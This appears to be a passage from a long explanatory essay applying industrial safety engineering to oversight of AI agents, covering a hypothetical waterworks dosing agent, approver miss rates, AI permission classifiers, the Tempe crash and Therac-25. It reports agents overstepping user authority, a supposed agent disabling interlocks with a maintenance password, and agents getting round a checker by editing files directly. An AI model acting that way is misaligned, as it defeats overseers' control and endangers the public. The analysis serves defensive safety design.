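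Across about 7,500 runs and 15 combinations of agent program and model, the rate ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%. The program made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but only 1.1% inside OpenHands, which tends to ask before it continues. Yet in AuthorizationBench, OpenHands overstepped in 18.1% of runs, barely less than the other two programs. The two studies used different tasks, models and versions, any of which could explain the gap. A published rate for an agent is therefore weak evidence of how often the same agent will overstep in another setting.

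The wording of the prompt also mattered. In 76 paired scenarios, Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 never overstepped when the prompt stated what the user had authorised, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the researchers deleted that statement. In the full set of 500, where other features of the scenarios also varied, the gap was only 2.6 percentage points, which could be chance. It is safer to test an agent with the instructions that staff will actually type, because a test prompt that lists every boundary may make the agent look more reliable than it is.

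A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks. That is close to AuthorizationBench's 19.2%, but probably by coincidence, because *SNARE*'s scenarios were also meant to elicit the behaviour and a different set would give a different figure.

### From hazard to target

To decide what violation rate is tolerable, engineers begin with a hazard analysis, in which they list what could go wrong, what could cause it and whom it would affect. They then sort the consequences into severity classes and give each class a tolerable frequency.

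*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, for example, sets stricter limits for more severe harm. If an overflowing tank could kill one person, a frequency below once in 100,000 years is broadly acceptable. For 11 to 50 deaths, the threshold is once in 10 million years. On a separate scale for environmental harm, a smell that draws one or two complaints becomes unacceptable only at about ten times a year.

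At the waterworks, a wasted drum of chlorine would belong in a minor class and an overdose that reaches customers in a severe one. Suppose the tolerable frequency for the overdose is 1 in 10,000 years. At that rate, 10,000 identical plants would average one overdose a year, and any one plant could have its first long before 10,000 years have passed.

To find the required reliability, an engineer divides the tolerable frequency by the number of demands a year, a rule that Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* reproduces from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). With 0.73 dangerous violations a year and a tolerable frequency of 1/10,000, the safeguards may fail with a probability of at most

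(1/10,000) / 0.73 ≈ 0.000137

or about 1 in 7,300. Together, they have to reduce the frequency of dangerous doses by a factor of 7,300.

The safety integrity levels of IEC 61508 show how demanding that is. For functions that operate on demand and only rarely, PR electronics, an instrument maker, gives these bands:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
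| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A single safeguard working alone would have to be at level 3, near the top of the band. The table applies only to low-demand functions, which the IEC defines as those facing no more than one demand a year. The waterworks, at 0.73 demands a year, just qualifies. If the agent's violation rate rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 700, the safeguard would face more than one demand a year, and engineers would have to specify it by its dangerous failures per hour instead.

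The probability is only part of what a level requires. The engineering company ABB describes verification as "far more than a quantitative exercise", because engineers must also examine how the system is built and whether its design process prevents systematic mistakes. A low measured miss rate is therefore not enough to qualify an AI monitor for level 3.

### Sharing the reduction among several safeguards

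Few plants would ask one safeguard to provide a 7,300-fold reduction. Layer of protection analysis divides the job. The analyst estimates F, how often something starts the dangerous sequence, and multiplies it by the probability that each safeguard fails:

f = F × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The result, f, is the frequency of the accident. A fuller version also multiplies by the probability of any necessary circumstances, such as somebody being near the tank, and adds up the results for every starting event. If f exceeds the tolerable frequency, a new safeguard must make up the shortfall. Where human error starts the sequence, F is the number of times people do the task each year multiplied by the chance of an error each time. The agent's figure of 0.73 comes from the same kind of calculation.

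Under the fuel storage guidance, a safeguard counts as a layer only if it can prevent the accident by itself, does not depend on another layer or on whatever started the sequence, and can be audited and tested. To prevent the accident by itself, it has to detect the danger, determine the response and act in time. An alarm alone does not qualify, because somebody has to respond to it. In the simplest form of the analysis, two safeguards that rely on the same sensor, valve or operator count as one.

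If the waterworks' pump controller, analyser and hand test fail independently, they let through 1 extreme dose in 10,000. The frequency of an overdose reaching the public is then

0.73 × 1/10,000 = 0.000073 a year

or about once in 13,700 years. That meets the target, and it does so without any credit for a human approver, whose miss rate the operator would first have to measure.

Now suppose that in 1 dangerous violation in 100 the agent uses the maintenance password to disable the controller and the analyser, leaving only the hand test, which fails 1 time in 10. The frequency becomes

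0.73 × (99/100 × 1/10,000 + 1/100 × 1/10) ≈ 0.0008 a year

or about once in 1,250 years, which is eight times the tolerable rate. The rare cases with the password now account for more than 90% of the risk. Buying a better analyser would hardly help, because the agent could switch off its alarm too. Removing the password from the file would restore the original figure.

Mistakes of this kind are common. HSE reviewed early analyses of tank overflows after Buncefield and found errors that included using optimistic figures for human error, counting the benefit of one operator twice, and leaving out common-cause failures.

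### Who may decide what is tolerable

Engineers can calculate that a design will cause an accident once in 13,700 years, but they can't calculate whether that rate is good enough. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), which grew out of a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear plant, argues that "the people who have to bear the risks" should make the final judgements, rather than experts alone. Those people are entitled to the best technical advice. The report also distinguishes accepting a risk, which means taking it more or less as it is, from tolerating it, which means living with it for the sake of some benefit and trusting that somebody controls it properly and will reduce it further where possible.

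HSE set a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year as the highest risk that any member of the public should have to tolerate from a large industrial plant. It suggested 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains that a risk between the two is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE adopted a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear stations, partly because it judged that they could broadly achieve it.

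These limits apply to one person's chance of dying, while the waterworks target applies to how often an overdose happens, so they can't be compared directly. Suppose that an overdose would kill 1 in 100 of the people who drink the water. At one overdose in 10,000 years, each customer's risk is 1 in a million a year, which HSE would call broadly acceptable. But in a town of 20,000, the same overdose would kill 200 people. A separate British criterion, which the fuel storage guidance quotes, says the risk is intolerable if a site is likely to have an accident that kills 50 or more people more often than once in 5,000 years. The waterworks target is stricter than that limit by only a factor of two, even though each customer's risk is broadly acceptable.

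The target should therefore not be left to the agent's developer or the utility. Both gain from a looser target, the developer through sales and the utility through lower staffing costs, while customers usually can't choose another water supplier. A regulator that consults the public has a better claim to decide. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends that decision makers take explicit steps to involve the public alongside the technical analysis. HSE records the opposing view that such figures are too uncertain for most people to grasp, and that discussing them only causes worry. That is a reason to explain the uncertainty, but it doesn't entitle the utility to choose for its customers.

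### The objection that the figures are falsely precise

The required reduction of "7,300 times" is more precise than the estimates used to calculate it. HSE calls the figures in its nuclear document "unavoidably broad estimates", and the waterworks' violation rate and share of violations that are dangerous are both assumptions. If one violation in 10 were dangerous instead of one in 100, the required reduction would be 73,000 times, and the three safeguards would fall well short. It is more honest to give the reduction as several thousand times and show how it changes with each assumption.

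AI agents make the problem worse because, as Pan and colleagues warn, evidence about them can stop being valid whenever they change. If a supplier updates its model every few months, the operator may never have a full year of data on one version. Engineers can estimate how fast a pump will wear out using data from thousands of similar pumps, but an update can suddenly raise or lower an agent's violation rate.

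This is a good reason to distrust the 0.73. It is a much weaker reason to distrust the target, because 1 in 10,000 years is a judgement about how much harm to tolerate and doesn't depend on which model is running. It also gives little reason to distrust the figures for physical safeguards, since a model update doesn't change a relief valve's probability of failure.

Process engineers already have a rule for control systems whose software changes without strict checks. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* does not let an operator claim that an ordinary control system has dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours, even if its record looks better. This is because minor changes to such systems may not receive the scrutiny that a safety system requires. A dosing agent does the work of an ordinary control system, so the same limit could reasonably apply. There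 are 8,760 hours in a year, so the lowest rate the operator could claim is about 0.09 dangerous failures a year, or one in 11 years. The other safeguards would then have to provide a nearly 900-fold reduction, however well the agent had performed in tests.

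## How much protection an approver gives

The waterworks met its target on paper without counting any protection from the approver, whose miss rate nobody had measured. Engineers have estimated human error rates for decades, but mostly for people following procedures or responding to alarms. In August 2026, two experiments measured how people approve an AI agent's actions, and in both the approvers missed far more than the usual engineering figures allow for.

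### What engineers assume about people

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely a person is to fail at a defined task. One of its oldest methods is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann described in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An analyst splits a job into steps and looks up an error probability for each one. For a person checking someone else's routine work, the handbook gives the chance of missing an error as about 0.1 with written materials and 0.2 without them. The chance falls to 0.01 if the checker has to take an active part, for example by making a measurement. Most of these numbers are expert judgements, so they are better for comparing ways of checking than for predicting the error rate at a particular plant.

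A quicker method, SPAR-H, is popular with regulators and industry. Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, explain that the analyst starts with a standard error rate and multiplies it by eight factors for the working conditions, such as time, stress and complexity:

P(error) = base rate × m₁ × m₂ × … × m₈

The online reference page *SPAR-H* lists base human error rates of 1 in 100 for diagnosis (working out what is happening and what to do about it) and 1 in 1,000 for action (carrying out a known step).

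Suppose an approver at the waterworks has to spot that a proposed dose is dangerous. This is a diagnosis, so the base rate is 0.01. The analyst judges the task moderately complex, which doubles the rate. The approver's screen shows a raw pump command instead of the chlorine level that would result, and SPAR-H multiplies by 10 for a poor display. If the other six conditions are ordinary, the estimate is

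0.01 × 2 × 10 = 0.2

so the approver would miss one dangerous change in five. Clicking "refuse" after spotting the problem is an action and adds only about 0.001. A clear display would bring the estimate down to 0.02.

That tenfold difference depends on whether an analyst calls a screen "poor" or "nominal", and two analysts might well disagree. None of the eight factors directly represents the effect of reaching the two-hundredth similar prompt of the day. A newer NRC method, IDHEAS-ECA, divides a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. An approver is probably most likely to fail at detection, because nothing marks the dangerous request as different from the others.

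### The customary 1 in 10

In layer of protection analysis, analysts customarily assign a failure probability of 0.1 to a person responding to an alarm. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, a paper published by AIChE, lists four conditions for using this figure: the response must be specific, auditable, independent and dependable. Nuisance alarms and floods of simultaneous alarms weaken the case for it. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool that tests whether the 0.1 is justified, based on the time available, the time the operator needs to decide and the quality of the alarm. The tool can indicate that a lower probability may be possible, but it cannot support a claim of 0.01.

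The Process Improvement Institute (2011), a consultancy, adds that the person must be physically able to carry out the response. It also warns that operators are almost always doing other tasks when an alarm sounds.

An approval prompt is unlikely to meet these conditions. An alarm sounds when a measurement has passed a limit, so the operator knows that something may be wrong, whereas a prompt appears for every change, safe or dangerous. The waterworks would see 200 prompts a day, with one every five days concerning a violation of any kind, and most process engineers would call an alarm with that record a nuisance. The approver's independence is also doubtful if they rely on the agent's own description of what the change will do. A utility that writes 0.1 next to "human approval" is therefore using a figure for responding to alarms, which is a different and easier job.

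### Watching for rare failures

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why overseeing an automated system is so hard. Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, then ask those same people to notice when the automation fails and take over. The operators get little practice, so their skills fade. If the computer decides faster than they can, or uses more information, they can't check its reasoning and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge adds that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators intervene so rarely.

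Laboratory research supports the concern about attention. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and to report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in Nature in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did.

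At the waterworks, only one dosing change in 100,000 is dangerous. Wolfe's results can't be extrapolated linearly to a rate that low, and a plant operator has knowledge that a laboratory volunteer lacks. Still, the results suggest that making violations rarer by improving the agent may raise the approver's miss rate, which would cancel some of the benefit.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, reconstructs what happened second by second. The woman behind the wheel was a supervisor rather than an approver, because the car carried on unless she intervened.

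The car's sensors detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier path. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed the system to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and then to brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. The operator was supposed to deal with such emergencies.

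She was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car had been moving on public roads. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

Other safeguards might have made up for her inattention, but Uber had removed them. The car, a Volvo, came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three,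 though the simulation assumed ideal sensors. In autumn 2017, Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car, which let it run more cars. That employee had mainly logged unusual events, which a new tablet made simple enough for the driver to do alone.

Uber could have checked how well the remaining safeguard worked, because a camera in each car faced the operator. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless somebody had reported a problem. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, had no disciplinary record and had earned a performance reward the previous quarter.

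The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It described her behaviour as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that usually works. A reliability engineer would find her lapse less surprising than the fact that Uber let the whole design depend on a safeguard whose failure probability it had never measured, even though it had recordings that would have given a rough estimate.

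### Two experiments on approvers

The 86.4% miss rate cited at the start of the discussion of oversight comes from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was about. The vendor changed only the text of one prompt, so nothing dangerous could run. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

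Chance is a minor concern with so many testers, as the 95% confidence interval for the overall catch rate of 13.6% runs from roughly 12% to 16%. The setting is a bigger problem, because the testers had nothing of their own at risk and, being paid to finish a coding task, may have assumed, correctly, that the test environment was safe. The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, but it may also have occurred because testers who got through 50 prompts before the dangerous one were faster clickers from the start.

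Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a reason to want a replication, ideally with people working on their own projects, but not to ignore the result. Anthropic recorded a simple yes or no from each tester, and the effect is very large. Even if careful professionals' true catch rate were four times the measured rate, they would still miss nearly half.

Anthropic also reports that its users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is much weaker evidence because most prompts concern harmless commands. Even a perfect approver at the waterworks would approve 99.9% of changes. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, so they evidently do read some of what it shows them. Plans are longer and rarer than permission prompts, and are written in ordinary language. However, users may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they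 have found a danger.

The participants in Yan's experiment, also from August 2026, didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided on each action individually together accepted 96 of 238 overreaching actions, or 40.3%.

| Overreaching action | Approved by (of 34) |
|---|---|
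| Phone the airport to confirm the flight | 30 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 |
| Read private messages | 12 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 |

Excluding the phone call, which inflates the average, the approvers accepted 32% of the overreaching actions, and some of them may have wanted the travel insurance. They also approved 94% of the actions that the task required, so they were not clicking at random. But preferences can't fully explain why people approved overreaching actions. Participants in another group, who set rules in advance, approved 24 of 56 that were of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Participants in every group reported feeling in control.

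The settings differ enough to explain why Yan's participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. More than a third of the actions Yan's participants reviewed were overreaching, while Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Yan described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, whereas the testers had to interpret commands. Yan's session was also short, at about eight seconds per action and under two and a half minutes in total, which left little time for fatigue. Neither experiment involved real consequences. An approver at a waterworks would have more at stake than either group, but would also face longer shifts and far rarer violations than Yan's participants.

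People describe their own habits more favorably. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports a survey in which 47.7% of software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully. A third said they skim them, a fifth said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents could choose more than one answer. About three quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The command in Anthropic's experiment was plainly dangerous, so the testers should have looked harder at it too.

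### A second model as approver

Approval by a second AI model has been the default mode of Anthropic's coding agent on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

In the system Anthropic's engineers describe, actions that can only read information go ahead without a check, and so do edits to files inside the project folder. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block them. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, which Anthropic tuned to block when in doubt. This pass blocks 8.5% of harmless actions. In a slower second pass, the model reconsiders the blocked actions and reasons before deciding. This reduces the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first pass had caught.

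The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also withholds the results that tools return, because an attacker could plant instructions in them. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and may try another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program prompts the user.

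The classifier did far better than the people on the commands planted in the tester experiment. It blocked 937 of 1,053, or 89%, and did no worse late in a session. Anthropic had earlier tested it on 52 dangerous actions that its agent had attempted during real work for employees, and it missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 8% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee had refused or that somebody had flagged afterwards. It therefore leaves out violations that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

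An independent test gave a much worse result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests for routine jobs such as cleaning up old files or restarting a service. The requests made the user's aim clear but deliberately left the exact targets ambiguous. The system let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority (confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

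Part of the gap comes from actions that the classifier never received. Of 253 actions that changed something, 93 were edits to files inside the project folder, which go ahead without a check. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an item, it often achieved the same result by editing the underlying file. Even among the 160 actions that reached it, the classifier had a miss rate of 70.3% and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the authorised actions. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the workload and do not consider the two results contradictory.

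Their explanation fits what Anthropic found about its own classifier. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A benchmark of ambiguous requests consists almost entirely of such cases.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test in November on newer versions of three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. In this sample, none was significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than an authorised one.

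Looking for the reason, the researchers found that in 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the agent had broken appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files from certain experiments. The benchmark's answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. It seems harsh to call this an error by the checker, but the checker still failed to protect the colleague whose files were deleted. A human approver who knew whose files they were might have stopped the deletion.

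Replacing the checker with a more capable model from the same company didn't solve the problem. Misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 in Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 in Qwen Code. In Claude Code they fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and the product treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked far more of the legitimate work.

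### When the agent and its checker fail together

To allow for common-cause failure, engineers use the beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that hit its twin at the same time. If two identical checkers each miss a dangerous action with probability p, the chance that both miss it is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.1, two checkers would both miss 1 dangerous action in 100 if they were fully independent, about 1 in 55 if β is 0.1, and about 1 in 19 if β is 0.5. Engineers typically use β values of up to about 0.1 for pairs of identical hardware.

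An agent and its checker need a slightly different formula, because the agent's violation is what puts the demand on the checker. Let m be the checker's ordinary miss rate, and let β now be the share of violations whose cause also makes the checker miss them. The miss rate on real violations is then

β + (1 − β)m

Suppose the waterworks, with 0.73 dangerous violations a year, had an independent checker with a miss rate m of 0.1. The checker would let a violation through about every 14 years. If half of the violations came from a flaw the checker shared, and it missed all of those, its miss rate would be 0.55 and it would let one through every two and a half years. An ordinary test of the checker might never reveal this, because it would use made-up dangerous actions rather than the ones this agent is prone to.

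Building the agent and its checker on the same model is an obvious way to get a high β. If the model takes "clear the old alarms" as permission to delete an alarm still in use, a second copy may well read the request the same way. The experiments that Pan and colleagues cite also suggest this. But using a different model may not be enough. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code used one model for both jobs and Codex used two different ones, yet the Codex checker missed more. The checkers judged different actions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of sharing a model.

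The missing rules in their study are a clearer example of a shared cause. An incomplete request led the agent to overstep and gave the checker no grounds to object, and a different vendor's model would have received the same request. When the researchers added a sentence to each request stating what the user had authorised, the checkers' miss rates on the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%.

People and models can share blind spots too, as a rough check of Anthropic's figures suggests. The classifier missed 116 of the planted commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. They would have caught about 16 if they had done as well on these as on the rest, so the commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people as well. Adding a human approver behind the classifier would have reduced the misses from 116 to 110.

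A second human approver's errors may also depend on the first's. NRC guidance on SPAR-H includes a separate step for this dependence, and THERP gives formulas for it. If each person has a miss rate of p, the second may still be highly dependent on the first, perhaps because they can see that a colleague has already approved. In that case, the second person's chance of missing what the first one missed is (1 + p)/2. With p = 0.1 that is 0.55, so the pair misses 5.5% of dangerous changes, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

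### What the approver is worth at the waterworks

In a simpler version of the waterworks, the only safeguards are an approver who checks every dosing change and the interlock in the pump controller. To keep dangerous overdoses to one in 10,000 years, the plant can let both safeguards fail together on at most 0.000137 of demands. If they fail independently, the interlock's maximum permitted failure probability is 0.000137 divided by the approver's failure probability.

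| Assumed failure probability of the approver | Origin of the figure | The interlock may fail with probability | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Customary credit for responding to an alarm | 0.0014 | 2 |
| 0.17 | Anthropic's classifier, 52 real cases | 0.0008 | 3 |
| 0.403 | Yan's approvers | 0.00034 | 3 |
| 0.81 | Anthropic's classifier, tested by Ji and colleagues | 0.00017 | 3 |
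| 0.864 | Anthropic's testers | 0.00016 | 3 |
| 1 | No approver | 0.00014 | 3 |

The utility could buy a level 2 interlock if it assumed the customary 0.1, but at 0.864 it would need a level 3 interlock, almost as reliable as if there were no approver. The 0.864 only illustrates how much the required level depends on this assumption. It isn't an estimate for plant operators, because nobody tested them, and the classifiers in the table have never judged a dosing change.

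An approver changes the level of interlock that the utility needs only if their miss rate is below about 14%, though one who misses more may still be useful in other ways. The confidence interval for the classifier's 17% includes that threshold, so those 52 cases would be too few to settle which interlock to buy, even if they had come from a waterworks.

A utility could respond by specifying the interlock as if there were no approver. In this example, it would need a somewhat more demanding device, level 3 instead of level 2, but the extra cost is at least predictable. An approver may still be worth keeping, because an interlock covers only the hazards its designers thought of, and a person may notice others.

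### Raising the catch rate

The most direct improvement is to ask less often. Suppose the pump controller automatically accepts small changes within a narrow band, which leaves five a day that need approval. If all 73 of the year's violations are among them, one prompt in 25 concerns a violation, up from one in 1,000. Wolfe's experiments and the testers' decline after 50 prompts both suggest that an approver would catch more. But in one of Yan's groups, a model let eight required actions through and asked about the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones. Participants still approved the overreaching actions 46.1% of the time, no less often than people who had to decide on all 18. Filtering also makes the filter itself a safeguard, because the approver never sees a violation that it lets through.

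Better prompts should also help, and they are easy to provide. In the SPAR-H estimate, which is a judgement rather than a measurement, a clear display reduced the miss rate from 0.2 to 0.02. The prompt at the waterworks could show the chlorine level that the change would produce, next to the permitted range. This figure should come from the plant's own instruments, because an approver who reads the agent's summary is partly relying on the agent to check itself.

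THERP estimates that checkers miss fewer errors when they take an active part in the check, so a more active form of approval may give more protection. Before seeing the agent's proposal, the approver could read the analyser and enter the dose they would choose, and the software could hold any change that differs from that dose by more than a set amount. This would make approval a second, independent calculation and give the approver the practice that Bainbridge feared automation would take away. Nobody could do it 200 times a day, so the number of prompts would have to be cut first.

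Mackworth's results support shorter spells on duty for people who have to watch continuously. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in its cars, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. A utility could make similar changes and then use planted tests to check whether they worked. It would also need to watch for staff who tire of the prompts and switch them off.

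The best-supported way to improve an AI approver is to write down what the agent may do. Across the ten model settings that Yang and colleagues compared using a common procedure, stating the rules reduced the miss rate from 58% to 9% and also reduced false blocks. Adding the results of the agent's earlier tool calls then reduced misses to 2%, though showing those results without the rules had brought no improvement. This finding is in tension with Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results as a defence against planted instructions, which the study did not test. A utility might resolve this tension by sending the approver only readings from trusted instruments.

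The rules also have to be binding. In one run, the Codex checker rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and it approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the effect was small or reversible. At the waterworks, a checker that approved actions on those grounds might let the agent raise an alarm setting slightly.

Yang and colleagues took their rules from the benchmark's answer key, so the rules were complete. A utility's first attempt probably wouldn't be, but a dosing agent has a narrow job and its contract fits in a short table. The agent should receive that table too. When the researchers gave the three agents the stated rules and reran all 128 jobs on each, the checkers had nothing to catch because no agent proposed an out-of-scope action.

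## Building interlocks and controlling their bypass

A complete list of rules kept the agents in that last experiment within their authority, but only because the models followed it. An interlock has to work even when a model breaks the rules, so it must act on the effect of a command, not its wording. A pump that cannot deliver more than 3 litres an hour limits the dose regardless of who sends the command or how they phrase it. An interlock must also be independent of the thing it limits, so that whatever produces a bad command can't also disable the protection. Finally, it must fail to a safe state, so that a lost signal or a power cut blocks the hazardous action.

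### How the Therac-25 lost its interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold from late 1982. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses from it, and some of them died. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), using lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators.

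The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target, using about 100 times the current needed for electron treatment, and a cone-shaped filter then absorbed much of the output. The target and filter sat on a turntable, along with the equipment for electron treatment. If the beam came on at X-ray strength while the turntable was in another position, the filter was not in the beam's path and the patient received far too much radiation.

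An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits to monitor the beam and mechanical interlocks to keep the machine operating safely. Its computer only added convenience to hardware that could work without it. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for these checks and decided not to duplicate all the hardware interlocks. AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 excluded programming errors. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the figure.

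In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, was preparing an electron treatment. She typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the "x" to "e" and pressed return through the remaining fields. One part of the program had already set the beam for X-rays, while another moved the turntable to the position for electrons. The software apparently had no check for such a mismatch. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of 6 units, although she had requested 202. She pressed "P" for "proceed", and the machine fired again.

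The patient was prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggested he had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months after the treatment. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, so the clinic put the machine back into service. In April a second patient received a fatal overdose after the same sequence of keystrokes. The clinic's physicist, working with the operator, then found that the fault appeared only when somebody edited the prescription quickly, as practised operators naturally did.

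The low reading of 6 units probably came from a radiation detector that the beam had overloaded. If so, the overload made an extreme overdose look like an underdose, which gave the operator a reason to continue.

Her decision to press "P" was also normal practice. The machine often paused with cryptic messages, and the operator's manual did not explain the malfunction codes. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Operators could clear a pause by pressing one key, and could do this five times before they had to reset the machine fully. One operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, and that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible. People who approve an AI agent's actions can develop the same habit, but a Therac-25 operator had even less information to judge by, because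 the display gave a false reading.

### The fault that the older hardware had hidden

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, investigated a recurring problem with his centre's Therac-20. Whenever a new class of students began to use it, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the problem disappeared for months. According to Leveson and Turner, Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions triggered the same software fault as in Tyler. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the fault was only a nuisance.

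The interlock prevented harm, but it also concealed the fault. AECL had reused routines from the Therac-20 in the Therac-25, and those routines appeared safe because separate hardware in the Therac-20 had been catching their errors. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system in which software runs, so software that was safe in one machine may be dangerous in another. Each blown fuse meant that a safeguard had been needed, and if somebody had recorded these events and looked for their cause, they might have found the fault before it hurt anyone.

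AECL also had warnings about the Therac-25 itself. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a consultant hired by the clinic recommended an independent device to check the turntable's position. In November, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to install one, and to make the machine end the treatment after a dose-rate malfunction. AECL instead cut the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three. It did not install the independent interlock at that time, and four more overdoses followed.

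An independent interlock can still miss a hazard if it measures the wrong thing. A position check alone would probably not have prevented the Tyler deaths, because the turntable was where the corrected prescription required but the beam was wrong for that position. An effective interlock would have had to compare the beam with the turntable's position, or measure the beam as the Therac-20's circuits did.

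AECL eventually added such protection. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's paper, describes a later review that called for ten hardware changes. The most significant were interlocks, independent of the computer, for electron-beam scanning and energy selection. An outside consultant had inspected the code for both functions and found no faulty path, but the code was too complex to give much confidence that none existed. The same argument applies more strongly to an AI model, whose behaviour nobody can establish by reading its code. Thirty years later, in *The Therac-25*, Leveson warned that software often controls the hardware backups that remain, which means they may not be independent.

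### Why an instruction to an AI agent is not an interlock

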